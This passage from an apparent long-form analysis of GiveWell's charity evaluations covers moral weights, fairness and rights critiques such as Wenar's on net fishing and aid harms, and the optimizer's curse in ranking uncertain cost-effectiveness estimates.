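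### How far the rankings depend on the weights

Changing the weights hardly affects the order of GiveWell's Top Charities, because all of them mainly save young children's lives and their scores rise or fall together. The changes in 2020 raised the scores of three of them by 4% to 13% relative to GiveDirectly. In 2017 GiveWell tried the values that governments typically use and found they wouldn't have changed its overall view of the charities it then recommended. Donors can enter their own weights in a GiveWell spreadsheet to see how the Top Charities would score.

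Comparisons between health and income programmes are less stable. GiveWell calculates that if it doubled the value of income, programmes that mainly raise incomes would score twice as high. Life-saving programmes would also score about 20% higher, because healthier children tend to earn more as adults. The table extends this rule to a fourfold increase, with all scores in units of today's benchmark.

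| Value of a life, in doubled incomes | Health programme scoring 16 | Health programme at the bar of 6 | GiveDirectly, taken as 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (GiveWell's standard ratio) | 16 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 19 | 7.2 | 7 |
| 25 | 26 | 9.6 | 14 |

A strong net campaign stays well ahead of cash throughout, partly because of its effect on later earnings, which is less certain than its effect on deaths. A health grant that only just meets the funding bar matches GiveDirectly once income counts double.

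GiveWell now accepts that some reasonable donors would count income gains double. GiveWell (2025) announced a trial in which it judges programmes that raise incomes as if saving a life were worth about 50 doubled incomes, with up to $10 million for grants in the first year. In June 2026, GiveWell (2026) still placed GiveDirectly's main programme below the threshold for such programmes. *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) gives that threshold as 6 times the benchmark and describes a $4.6 million grant to test three variations that might reach it. One gives shopkeepers money to stock up before their customers receive cash. GiveWell's best guesses for the three range from 4 to 6 times the benchmark.

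That threshold looks too high for the purpose. By GiveWell's arithmetic, when income counts double, an income programme scoring 6 on the standard weights is as good as a health programme scoring 10. Health programmes now need to score only 6, so the matching score for an income programme would be 3.6, which is within GiveDirectly's range of 3 to 4. GiveWell calls this arithmetic a simplification, and the gains to neighbours of GiveDirectly's recipients may be smaller than GiveWell expects. But on these figures, a donor who counts income double has little reason to prefer GiveWell's weakest health grants to GiveDirectly.

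## Fairness, rights and harm to recipients

A donor who accepts all of GiveWell's moral weights could still object to where the money goes, because a total of benefits doesn't show who receives them or who is harmed. Two programmes with the same total can differ greatly in both.

### Who gets the benefits

Gabriel imagines a donor who can divide a sum equally between two villages in different countries or give it all to one, which would do slightly more good overall. A donor who cares only about total welfare would give it all to one village. The villages don't know about each other, so an unequal gift wouldn't cause resentment or let one dominate the other. The main remaining reason to divide the money is that equality matters in itself. Many people think it does, because it seems unfair for help to depend on where someone happens to be born.

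Equality requires giving up very little in this example, but it can require giving up much more in practice. At GiveWell's 2024 estimates for seasonal malaria medicine ($3,500 per life saved in Borno and $6,500 in Togo), spending $13 million entirely in Borno would save about 3,700 lives, while splitting it equally between the two places would save about 2,900. An egalitarian can say that children in Togo have an equal claim to the medicine, but has to explain why an equal split justifies saving over 800 fewer lives.

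Giving priority to the worst off is a different principle from equality, because it depends on how badly off people are and not on the gap between them. In Gabriel's example, one programme lifts literate men in cities out of poverty. Another works with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, and raises overall welfare by less. The poorest people are often expensive to help because they live in remote places and face several problems at once, such as chronic illness and social exclusion. Donors who always choose the programme with the larger total gain in welfare may therefore repeatedly pass over the poorest people.

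GiveWell's unit of value already favours poorer people to some extent. Doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $400 a year costs half as much as doubling it for someone who lives on $800, and GiveWell counts the two gains equally. But this is only because a dollar helps a poorer person more. Someone who thinks that benefits to worse-off people matter more would also count the poorer person's doubling for more than the other.

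Gabriel suggests that evaluators could offer such donors an analysis with *distribution weights*, which count a benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off. Suppose the city programme produces 1,000 units of welfare and the rural one 700. If each rural unit counts 1.5 times, the rural total rises to 1,050 and exceeds the city's, but at 1.2 times it reaches only 840. Evaluators would have to defend their choice of weight, another number on which reasonable people disagree.

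To test the importance of rights, Gabriel imagines a country where dangerous factories have lifted many people out of poverty but killed some of their workers. Campaigners ask a donor to help them win new safety laws, which would also reduce jobs. He expects most effective altruists to refuse, even if they had nothing else to fund, because poor people are better off with the factories than without them. Someone who thinks workers have a right to protection would answer that higher incomes for many people can't justify the deaths of a few.

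This argument applies more clearly to a factory owner than to a donor. A donor who doesn't fund the campaign hasn't injured anyone, and the people who would lose their jobs are poor too. Gabriel also accepts that respecting rights is often the best way to increase welfare, because trying to calculate the greatest good directly is unreliable.

Effective altruists could reply that equality, priority and rights have no value in themselves, or that only governments need to consider them. Gabriel objects that effective altruists may be wrong about morality, and that these replies would put off people who care about fairness. He proposes using equality and priority to break ties between programmes whose estimates are too close to separate. He also wants a *rights audit* to check whether a recommended programme seriously harms particular people. Evaluators could give donors with different values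 different lists of programmes, then look for programmes that appear on every list.

GiveWell has done something similar, though not necessarily because of Gabriel. It has let donors enter their own moral weights and has tried a higher value for income. Both options change the value of income relative to health, whereas Gabriel wanted a way to favour the worst off. Tie-breaking should be easier to adopt, because GiveWell already considers other factors when two estimates are close. Its Top Charities would probably appear on most of the lists anyway, since a child who dies of malaria at two is among the worst off by almost any standard.

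### Aid as a drug with side effects

In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, an article for WIRED, the philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) compares aid to a drug with side effects. A charity's medicines may work as intended but also free up money for an oppressive regime or strengthen a local boss. Wenar objects to donors and charities claiming that all they do is improve poor people's lives. In his view, GiveWell resembles a drug company that reports the benefits of its products and omits the harms, except that with aid, the poor people who are harmed may not be the ones who benefit. He doesn't argue that aid fails, and he says that giving can be admirable.

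Two of Wenar's examples involve GiveWell's Top Charities. Some people fish with the nets that the Against Malaria Foundation funds, which may deplete fish stocks. New Incentives takes cash into dangerous parts of northern Nigeria, where armed men have attacked places that hold cash. GiveWell's analysis mentions a report that a bandit looking for the charity's money killed two people and kidnapped two children. Wenar complains that GiveWell left both harms out of its calculations while readily putting numbers on uncertain benefits.

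GiveWell replied that its research does consider side effects, and that most of Wenar's information was publicly available on its website. This reply answers a charge of concealment better than one of miscalculation, because GiveWell can mention a killing on its website without including it in its calculations.

Wenar says that GiveWell leaves harms out of its calculations and doesn't tell donors about them prominently enough. Gabriel's argument about rights suggests, more radically, that some harms are wrong even when the benefits are larger. Better measurement can help with the complaint about the calculations, but not with the other two.

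### How large the harms are

The New York Times reported in January 2015 (Wenar says 2016) that people were fishing with mosquito nets. GiveWell's *Putting the problem of bed nets used for fishing in perspective* (2015) summarises the concern that these nets trap more fish than ordinary fishing nets and that their insecticide kills fish, although the newspaper described the risk to people as minimal. According to Wenar, GiveWell called the evidence limited and said the concerns largely didn't apply to the Against Malaria Foundation's nets.

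A decade later, partly in response to recent criticism, GiveWell built a rough model of the damage. The table shows GiveWell's best guesses for a campaign covering one million people. A "hot spot" is an area where nearly everyone fishes with the nets and people were already overfishing.

| Effect of the campaign | Average area | Hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in fishing intensity | 4% | 43% |
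| Fall in fish stocks | 2% | 35% |
| Child deaths from worse nutrition | 1 | 72 |
| All harm from net fishing, in equivalent child deaths | 2 | 182 |
| All benefits of the nets, in equivalent child deaths averted | 882 | 529 |
| Overall change in cost-effectiveness | Down by less than 1% | Down by about 60% |

The average harm is small mainly because most families eat little fish. About 165,000 of the million people are under five, and roughly 825 of them die of acute malnutrition each year. Fish supplies about 4% of people's protein, and families would partly replace any fish they lost, so GiveWell estimates that losing all of it would raise acute malnutrition by only 1%. Losing 2% of the fish for five years would therefore cause about one death (825 × 5 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.8). GiveWell then more than doubles the harm to allow for lost income, exposure to insecticide and other effects.

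In hot spots, more of the loss comes from nets that no longer protect anyone from malaria. GiveWell guesses that people there sleep under their nets for 60% as long as people elsewhere, which lowers the benefit from 882 to 529 before any damage to the fishery is counted. It thinks hot spots account for fewer than 1 in 200 distributions, but in one survey on Lake Tanganyika in Tanzania, more than 80% of households had fished with the nets at some point.

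These numbers are guesses based on limited surveys and models of fish populations. GiveWell knows of no direct evidence that fish yields are worse where campaigns have distributed nets. It still thinks a campaign in a hot spot could plausibly do more harm than good, and it can't yet identify hot spots in advance. The average result is much less uncertain, because even if the harm were ten times as large as GiveWell thinks, it would cancel only about 2% of the benefit.

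GiveWell thinks 0.1% to 0.5% of people fish with mosquito nets, but Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Should we be worried about mosquito net fishing?* cites a higher figure from Rethink Priorities, 1.2% of nets. Net fishing can also help people. Rethink Priorities' *Impact of mosquito nets on fisheries* notes that free nets may let more women fish, which could give them more independence, and that small fish eaten whole may provide more micronutrients. GiveWell's model doesn't include these benefits.

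The killings in Nigeria have even less effect on the total. GiveWell's *New Incentives* (2024) records that the charity enrolled 1.39 million infants in the first 11 months of 2023, at about $18 each, or roughly $25 million in total. Even at $6,000 per death averted, the top of GiveWell's range at the time, that money would prevent about 4,200 deaths. Violence would have to kill more than 400 people in those 11 months to cancel a tenth of the benefit. Wenar is right that the few reports GiveWell has seen don't establish how often attacks happen, and an independent investigation would be worthwhile. But the investigation would have to find far more violence than those reports describe to change the recommendation.

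Charities that hand out money also risk fraud, which GiveDirectly reports on publicly. Known fraud fell from 0.31% of the money it transferred in 2023 to 0.19% in 2024, according to GiveDirectly (2025). GiveDirectly's *risks we faced delivering cash in 2025* (2026) reports that fraud was below its target that year, although two programme designs carried a higher risk. These rates cover only the fraud that staff discovered, and they don't measure how it affects a poor family to expect a payment and not receive it.

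Some harms could be large without appearing in these figures. Wenar cites studies finding that infant mortality can rise when charities hire health workers away from government jobs, and that aid can lead to more deadly attacks by insurgents. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a review of weaknesses in its own work, GiveWell gives itself 4 out of 10 for investigating factors its models may miss, and says it hasn't thought systematically about how programmes affect one another. It has made more progress on what happens when a programme ends. For instance, if New Incentives stops paying, parents who have come to expect money may not bring their next child to be vaccinated. GiveWell now estimates that the end of payments lowers the programme's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30% in new states, far more than the average harm from net fishing.

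Wenar was right that GiveWell's calculations left out harms, but as far as anyone can tell, the ones he emphasised most are too small to matter to the average result. GiveWell's best defence would be to look as hard for harms as for benefits. It can't easily claim that side effects are too uncertain to include, because it added 53% to its estimate for nets in Ituri to cover effects outside the main model.

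### What to tell donors

Wenar wants GiveWell's front page to show the number of deaths it believes it has caused next to the number of lives it has saved. He says he asked Holden Karnofsky, more than a decade earlier, whether GiveWell would mention possible harms whenever it asked for money. Karnofsky agreed that highlighting them made sense and promised to make the website clearer.

Richard Chappell thinks Wenar's approach would mislead people. He compares it to an article about deaths from vaccines that mentions only in passing that vaccines save far more people than they hurt. Every fact in it could be true, yet readers would come away more afraid of vaccines than of the disease. Chappell also objects that Wenar asks readers to imagine people they love suffering because of aid, but never to imagine them dying because no aid came. He expects articles like Wenar's to discourage donations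 and so lead to more children dying.

Chappell's comparison with vaccines supports publishing a net figure, which donors need to choose between charities. It doesn't support saying little about harms, because vaccine makers list side effects in the leaflet. Unlike a patient, a donor to GiveWell has little personal reason to look for the risks, because a depleted fishery in Tanzania will never affect them. A short account of known harms, linked from each estimate of cost per life saved, would inform donors without suggesting that the harms are as large as the benefits.

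In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) discusses another reply, by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Pettigrew takes Wenar to be arguing that GiveWell's charities have bad effects as well as good ones, and that nobody can be certain which will occur. He answers that neither fact is a good enough reason to stop giving. He also rejects the idea that donors should help only where they have personal ties, because most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty. If everyone helped locally, many of the people in greatest need would get nothing.

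Schliesser agrees with much of this and sees no reason to criticise people who give to GiveWell. But he thinks Pettigrew overlooks an important part of Wenar's argument, that aid reliably benefits the people who make careers in it and changes who holds power locally, while its effect on the poorest is less clear. A commenter on his post says both philosophers misread Wenar, who wanted to help poor people build their own institutions, not to replace aid with personal kindness.

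### When a larger benefit isn't enough

Wenar's comparison with medicine overlooks who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. Someone who takes a blood thinner bears the risk but also gets the benefit, and has usually agreed to the treatment. A net campaign can protect children in one village and damage the catch of a family in another, and nobody asks that family for permission. Even if the campaign does far more good than harm, the family still has a valid complaint.

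A strict rule against harming anyone would go too far, because it would prohibit most vaccination campaigns. Vaccines occasionally injure a child, but nobody knows beforehand which one, and each child is safer vaccinated, so every family has good reason to accept the risk. Families beside a heavily fished lake have less reason to accept the risk of people fishing with mosquito nets, because they can predict that the harm will fall mostly on them. GiveWell estimates that these communities still gain more from the nets than they lose. That makes the campaign easier to justify, but not to a family that loses its income and would have avoided malaria anyway.

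The bandit, not New Incentives, is responsible for the killings, but a charity that can foresee attacks has a duty to reduce the danger. GiveWell reports that New Incentives works only with clinics that are safe to visit during the day, and that its field officers collect the cash on the day of a vaccination session or the day before. A rights audit could check whether these precautions are adequate and whether the charity compensates victims. It could also require GiveWell to look for hot spots of fishing with nets before funding a campaign. GiveWell now plans to ask local partners where this happens and what the partners will do about it, which is close to an audit of that one harm.

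### Consent and control

To show how aid can feel to recipients, Wenar imagines Chinese trillionaires sending health pills to a school in an impoverished America. Teachers hand out the pills without asking parents, and some children become ill. He based the story on a mass deworming programme in Tanzania, where parents rioted after learning that schools had given their children pills. Better health on average doesn't remove the parents' objection, because they wanted to make the decision themselves.

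Some programmes leave more room for choice. A family can refuse to sleep under a net, and caregivers in Nigeria can decide whether to bring a baby to the clinic. But a mother who wants the money from New Incentives must let the charity collect her personal data. Staff photograph her with her child and the cash, and the charity uses Amazon's image-recognition software to look for people who claim twice. These checks protect donors' money and help it reach the right families. They also require the mother to give up a lot of privacy for payments that total about $9.50, according to GiveWell, and that she may badly need.

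Wenar also dislikes the claim that a donor "saves" a child. The mother who accepts and uses a net also makes a difference, so he would rather say the donation gave her the opportunity to save her own child. This wording doesn't change how much good the donation does, but it may change how donors think about her opinions.

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein objects that recipients have no say in how effective altruists try to help them. GiveWell does survey people's preferences, and local opinion sometimes supports its choices. According to Effective Altruism New Zealand, traditional leaders in Zambia blamed fishing with mosquito nets for their declining catch but insisted that the nets must keep coming. But GiveWell is free to ignore survey results, and people who depend on nets or vaccination payments cannot remove it the way voters can remove a health minister who neglects them.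 Cash lets recipients choose how to spend a donation, though donors still decide who gets it.

### Charities and governments

Emily Clough, a political scientist, argues that charities can weaken public services by running their own services alongside them. Suppose a charity opens clinics in half the villages of a district and recruits nurses from government clinics in the other half. Before it arrives, 50 of every 1,000 young children die in each group of villages. Deaths then fall to 40 in the villages with new clinics and rise to 60 in the other half. A trial comparing the two groups would find that the clinics saved 20 children per 1,000, even though the death rate across the district is unchanged.

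In this example, the harm to the comparison villages appears in the trial as a benefit of the charity. If the government instead responds by cutting its health budget everywhere, both groups may suffer equally, in which case the comparison won't show the harm. GiveWell's adjustments for other funders' behaviour can account for money that a government would have spent, but they don't obviously cover a nurse who changes jobs or parents who stop demanding a better clinic.

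Angus Deaton also worries about how outside money affects politics. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes has a reason to serve them. If foreigners pay for health care, the government can neglect its citizens with less risk, and they have less reason to hold it to account. Wenar similarly asked GiveWell whether one of its early recommendations, a charity that gave out nets in Madagascar, was taking over from the national health service, which had been providing nets itself. Karnofsky answered that he was confident well-run charities like this one did more good than harm overall.

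The evidence shows that charities can displace government services, but not how often they do. Wenar describes health workers leaving government jobs, and Gabriel cites evidence that services from outside the state can reduce its capacity in some circumstances, with the worst-off people losing most. Neither source gives a rate that GiveWell could apply to nets in Chad. If a government would not have distributed nets, a charity that does so isn't replacing a government campaign, though it may make a future one less likely. Refusing to fund nets would put children at risk now in the hope that their government would eventually do more.

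Clough's criticism doesn't apply well to New Incentives, because it sends families to government clinics, where government staff give the vaccines. It also helps officials find and fix shortages. This should increase the use of public services, but Deaton's worry still applies because foreign donors pay for the incentives. Charities have trouble avoiding both problems, since they may draw away a government's staff and patients if they work around it, and may let it rely on their money if they work through it. That reliance could become large in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where GiveWell expects to provide most of the money for the next mosquito net campaigns.

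Gabriel adds that private donors, unlike politicians, don't have to justify their decisions to voters. Some members of Nigeria's federal government oppose New Incentives, and GiveWell lists this among its main reservations because it could threaten the programme's long-term future. These officials are part of a government that Nigerians elect, so their objections deserve to be answered as well as counted as a risk, even though they may be wrong about the programme, which appears to save thousands of lives a year.

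## Ranking charities when the estimates are uncertain

When evaluators fund the programmes with the highest estimates, they introduce a further error, because those estimates will tend to be too high even if each estimate on the full list is as likely to be too low as too high.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. In the paper's simplest case, someone chooses among three options that are all worth exactly zero, using estimates with a typical error of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Choosing the option with the highest estimate therefore means overestimating its value by 0.85 on average.

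The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the size of this reduction in a correction to their paper. All values in the table are in units of the typical error.

| Gap between each option and the next | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
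| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation. In that row, someone picks the right option almost three times out of four but still expects too much from it.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator comparing 30 programmes. Their true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or about 25%. The top-ranked programme was truly the best one slightly more than half the time, and was usually among the true top three when it wasn't. This evaluator should still fund the top-ranked programme, but should expect it to save fewer lives than estimated.

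The results were much worse when some programmes were harder to estimate than others. titotal made the errors four times as large for half of the 30 programmes, without making those programmes any better or worse on average. One of these speculative programmes then ranked first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programmes and funding the best of the others would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

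### Discounting the less certain estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to average each estimate with a prior, as GiveWell in effect did for deworming. They also give a rule for how much weight the estimate should get, with the rest going to the prior:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (error spread ÷ true spread)²)

The error spread is how far estimates typically fall from the truth, and the true spread is how much programmes really differ. When the error spread is small compared with the true spread, the weight is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes.

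Suppose an evaluator expects programmes of a certain kind to be worth 5 times the benchmark on average, with a spread of 5 in their true values. The evaluator is comparing two of these programmes, only one of which has been studied well.

| Programme | Estimate | Error spread | Weight on the estimate | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well studied | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Speculative | 25 | 15 | 0.1 | 7 |

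The speculative programme has the higher estimate but the lower best guess. It would need an estimate of 80 to draw level.

The ranking depends just as much on the true spread. If speculative programmes really differ by 15 instead of 5, because a few are enormous successes, the weight on the second estimate rises to 0.5 and the best guess to 15, which makes the speculative programme the better choice. People who favour risky giving and people who favour proven programmes could therefore agree about every estimate but rank the programmes differently because they disagree about the true spread.

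In titotal's simulation, the formula gives a weight of 0.8 to the ordinary programmes and 0.2 to the speculative ones. The 0.8 also explains the 25% overestimate, since the true value averages 80% of the estimate and 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25. With these weights, the evaluator chose an ordinary programme about 90% of the time, made the right choice between the two kinds about 75% of the time, and saved more lives than with any of the simpler rules.

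But titotal chose both spreads, and so knew them. A real evaluator sees only the estimates, whose spread reflects both true differences between charities and errors. If the estimates have a spread of 10, the true spread could be 8 and the error spread 6, or the other way round. The weight on the estimate would be 0.64 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. With a prior of 5, an estimate of 25 would shrink to about 18 or to about 12, and the evaluator can't tell from the estimates alone which is right.

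*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a similar paper that came out a year after Smith and Winkler's and used the same general method, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Statisticians can apply this method with some confidence when they have good data on a group of similar cases, but charity evaluators rarely have such data.

Estimates for different programmes can also share errors. If two malaria programmes rely on the same count of malaria deaths and the count is too high, both will look too good, but the error won't favour one over the other. A correction that assumed the errors were independent would then be too large. It would also be too large if researchers had already checked the leading programmes closely and corrected some of the chance errors that put them in the lead.

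### Karnofsky's objection to literal estimates

GiveWell had raised most of these points by 2011. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky criticised donors who ranked charities by a rough formula and ignored how rough it was. One of his examples was Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, who had argued that a deworming charity would be a good choice even if it wasted 26% of its money, because the cost of averting a year of lost health would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60. His argument allowed for waste but not for the chance that the $3.40 was wrong. That figure came from the estimate in which GiveWell found errors of about a hundredfold.

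Karnofsky compared charities to restaurants. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted its rankings for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. A beer with three 5-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70. Karnofsky believed the site had once used more imaginary reviews, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones when it cut the number. The site didn't explain why it chose ten.

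He also worried that if donors looked only at a programme's estimated value, a charity could attract money by announcing that it ran the best-rated kind of programme, without publishing anything about how well it did so.

Some donors cautiously multiply a rough estimate by 10% or 1%. Karnofsky thought such discounts could be far too small for extravagant claims. Suppose a typical action is worth zero, give or take 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error as large as the claim. The formula gives a best guess of X ÷ (X² + 1), so an action claimed to be worth 10 is valued at about 0.1, and one claimed to be worth a million at about one millionth. Someone who instead gave the larger claim a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true would value the action at 100. The formula gives less weight to bigger claims with equally poor support, whereas a fixed discount gives them more, which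 would let anyone win the donor's money by exaggerating enough.

Toby Ord replied that Giving What We Can already adjusted estimates informally in this way, and that Karnofsky was objecting to badly calculated expected values, not to choosing the charity with the highest one. He also questioned the formula's use of a bell curve. Some health programmes, for instance, save more money than they cost, so their cost-effectiveness has no upper limit. If a few programmes are far better than the rest, a very high estimate is more credible than a bell curve implies.

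Karnofsky didn't want evaluators to apply the formula mechanically either. To choose a prior for a deworming charity, they would have to decide whether to compare it with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charitable spending, and they had no reliable average for any of these. He preferred to rely on intuition, state it openly and give more credit to conclusions with several unrelated kinds of support. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, agreed that the formula was better for showing why literal estimates mislead than for calculating accurate ones.

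A calculation by David Barry, a commenter, shows how much the prior matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of such charities differ by a factor of 10, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost is about $4,500.

### When nobody knows the prior

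In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser called the solution to the optimizer's curse "rather straightforward". Chris Smith, who was the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his two and a half years there, disagrees. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argues that the method suits an organisation with long records of both its forecasts and the measured results. He says most effective altruists have neither, so they invent priors and treat them like data.

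Chris Smith calls this a wrong-way reduction, the writer David Chapman's term for answering a hard question with a simple method that requires something nobody has. Suppose researchers have tested one dose of a vitamin and a charity plans to give three times as much. An evaluator could assume a 50% chance that the benefit more than triples, but that figure would only disguise ignorance. Smith would rather consult someone who knows about vitamins.

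He also argues, against Karnofsky, that anyone who can describe their prior can put it into the formula, however poorly they can justify it. If Karnofsky thinks the calculation is seldom reasonable, he may be relying on ordinary good judgment, and calling that a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more exact than it is.

Chris Smith suggests looking for programmes that seem good for several independent reasons. For example, trials have found that mosquito nets reduce deaths, malaria tends to decline where people get nets, and researchers have separately shown that the insecticide kills mosquitoes. He also favours programmes whose results show up soon enough to correct a mistaken estimate.

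He is right that evaluators don't have the data for an exact correction. But refusing to choose a prior doesn't remove the problem, because a donor who ranks charities by gut feeling will also put overrated ones at the top. titotal thinks the problem is probably worse with gut feeling, since a hunch is usually less accurate than a calculation. A donor who picks nets over an untested programme with a higher estimate is already discounting that estimate by an unstated amount.

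### Haber's rule and GiveWell's answer

In 2022 GiveWell invited the public to criticise its models and received 49 eligible entries. Noah Haber shared first place and won $20,000 for an essay arguing that GiveWell was probably giving too much money to uncertain programmes. Haber proposed replacing each number in a model with a range of possible values. A Monte Carlo simulation would then draw a random value from every range, calculate the result and repeat this thousands of times. GiveWell would rank programmes by a cautious figure from the results, such as the 20th percentile, which the true value has an 80% chance of exceeding if the ranges are right.

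In its first response, GiveWell conceded that it had no rule for penalising more uncertain programmes, only ad hoc adjustments such as the one for deworming. A year later, in December 2023, it concluded that it was mostly dealing with the problem already, by adjusting doubtful inputs before they entered its models. The large discount for deworming was in place on both dates, so GiveWell had changed its opinion of whether such discounts were enough.

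GiveWell objects to Haber's rule mainly because it would count the same doubt twice. Suppose that after all its discounts, GiveWell's best guess is 10 times the benchmark for one programme, with a standard deviation of 2, and 12 times for another, with a standard deviation of 8. Under a bell curve, the 20th percentiles are about 8.3 and 5.3, so Haber's rule would pick the first programme, although the second is expected to do more good. If 12 is the right average, that choice gives up benefits in return for certainty, which may comfort the donor but doesn't help recipients as a group.

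This is a good objection if the best guesses are right. Haber's rule makes more sense for estimates that nobody has discounted yet. Even then, the 20th percentile is an arbitrary cutoff, because the right discount depends on the prior as well as the uncertainty. GiveWell said if it ever adjusted final results instead of inputs, it would pull each result towards a prior for that programme.

It prefers adjusting inputs because its researchers can judge them more easily. For example, it is much easier to judge whether deworming pills could plausibly raise adult income by 10% than whether a deworming programme could be worth 15 times the benchmark.

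### The ranges GiveWell promised

GiveWell accepted part of the criticism. It promised to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for the main inputs in its models, and to simulate a similar range for the final estimate in some cases, such as the Top Charities. In an early example, GiveWell's best guess for a net campaign in Uganda was 18 times the value of cash, and the middle half of the results ran from 7 to 27 times.

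GiveWell has published ranges for single inputs, including those for vitamin A in Guinea and the malaria death rate in Ituri, but has been slower to publish ranges for its final estimates. It later acknowledged that it hadn't added them and should, explaining that it had run into problems with the full simulations and had put updating its models first. Its general account of its cost-effectiveness work (GiveWell, 2026), updated in September, gives no range for any programme.

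Testing an estimate by changing one input at a time makes it look more certain than it is. Suppose a model multiplies four inputs, and each could easily be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the result could just as easily be off by a factor of 2.25, but a reader who saw only the four separate ranges would have to work that out.

Uncertainty ranges that cover only some sources of uncertainty can also distort a comparison between charities. In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Tanae Rao imagines one charity supported by precise trials from a setting very different from its own, and another supported by less precise trials from the place where it works. If the evaluator includes only the statistical uncertainty in the trials, the second charity's impact looks more uncertain, although the bigger doubt may be whether the first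 charity's trials apply to its setting at all.

Rao also applied a version of Smith and Winkler's correction to GiveWell's Top Charities, and New Incentives fell from second place to fourth. With only an eighth of the uncertainty included, the order stayed the same. The result depends on a severe prior of about 3.3 times the benchmark, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Under that prior, only about 1 in 30,000 programmes would be worth 10 times the benchmark, yet GiveWell believes it funds many such programmes each year. Rao used convenient assumptions, called the approach rough, and no longer endorses every argument in the post. The exercise shows that a correction could change the order of the Top Charities, but it's weak evidence against New Incentives.

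### Whether adjusting inputs is enough

titotal isn't fully convinced by GiveWell's defence, because GiveWell seems to examine each programme separately and ignore the fact that it then picks the winners. In theory this doesn't matter. If every estimate is a correct best guess given all the evidence, the programmes at the top will on average do as much good as GiveWell expects, however many it compared. Smith and Winkler's method relies on exactly this, and it needs no second correction for the choice itself.

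The discounts contain errors too, so ranking favours programmes that GiveWell discounted too little. Suppose a model has five inputs, each with a remaining error of about 20%, and each could look reasonable to the researcher who checked it. Together they produce an error of about 45%. If the programmes' real differences are also about 45%, then on a proportional scale half of the apparent difference between a leading programme and an average one is error. A programme that looks three times as good as the average would probably be only about 1.7 times as good.

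GiveWell found some inputs that it hadn't adjusted at all. These included the noisy tests of insecticide resistance and figures implying that rotavirus causes 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in Bihar, India, and 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. The Bihar figure implied that a rotavirus vaccine would prevent almost none of these deaths there. GiveWell thought the difference between the two places implausible and warned that dividing data by age, region and disease makes it easy to choose places because of noise. Correcting the figures would have changed its estimates for vaccination only slightly, since rotavirus is one of several diseases the vaccines prevent. But as of December 2023, GiveWell hadn't checked every assumption in its Top Charity models, and had spent even less time on those for smaller programmes.

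Different researchers may also treat the same question differently. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* compares its assumptions about indirect deaths, the deaths a programme prevents from causes other than the disease it targets. For each direct death prevented, GiveWell had assumed 0.75 indirect ones for nets and malaria medicine but more than 2 for water chlorination. A malaria programme that prevented 100 direct deaths would be credited with preventing 175, and a water programme with more than 300. The difference may be real, but GiveWell said it hadn't done enough work to know. If it isn't, water programmes rank too high, and checking each model separately wouldn't reveal the error.

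GiveWell checks its final results against its researchers' judgement. If one programme comes out at 20 times the benchmark and another at 10, but the researchers don't believe the first is twice as good, they reconsider the inputs responsible for the difference. This can catch serious mistakes, but it can also lead researchers to examine surprising results more closely than ones they like, which would bring the estimates closer to their expectations whether or not those are correct.

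### Errors in the model itself

A simulation can only vary what is in the model. For deworming, it could vary the price of the pills and the effect on income many times without testing GiveWell's assumption that infections would return if treatment stopped. The resulting range might look cautious and still leave out the largest source of error. GiveWell makes this point against Haber's rule, but it applies equally to GiveWell's own adjustments, since researchers can't discount an input that nobody thought to include.

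GiveWell therefore also considers expert opinion and whether the case for a programme makes sense without the numbers. It asked decision-makers at three investment firms and a global health organisation how they handled uncertainty, and none would rely entirely on a quantitative model. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that donors should be more hesitant when they doubt the reasoning behind a probability, even if they have already adjusted the probability.

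These other considerations help most when they don't share the model's assumptions. For example, a group of experts adds less evidence than its size suggests if its members have read the same trials as GiveWell. GiveWell admits that it has no settled way to weigh such opinions consistently across grants, so they could introduce favouritism as well as good judgement.

### When a donor should choose differently

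If a donor's options are about equally uncertain and come from similar groups of programmes, the correction lowers all the high estimates but leaves them in the same order. The donor should make the same choice but expect less from it. Someone choosing between two bed net campaigns with equally good data is roughly in this position.

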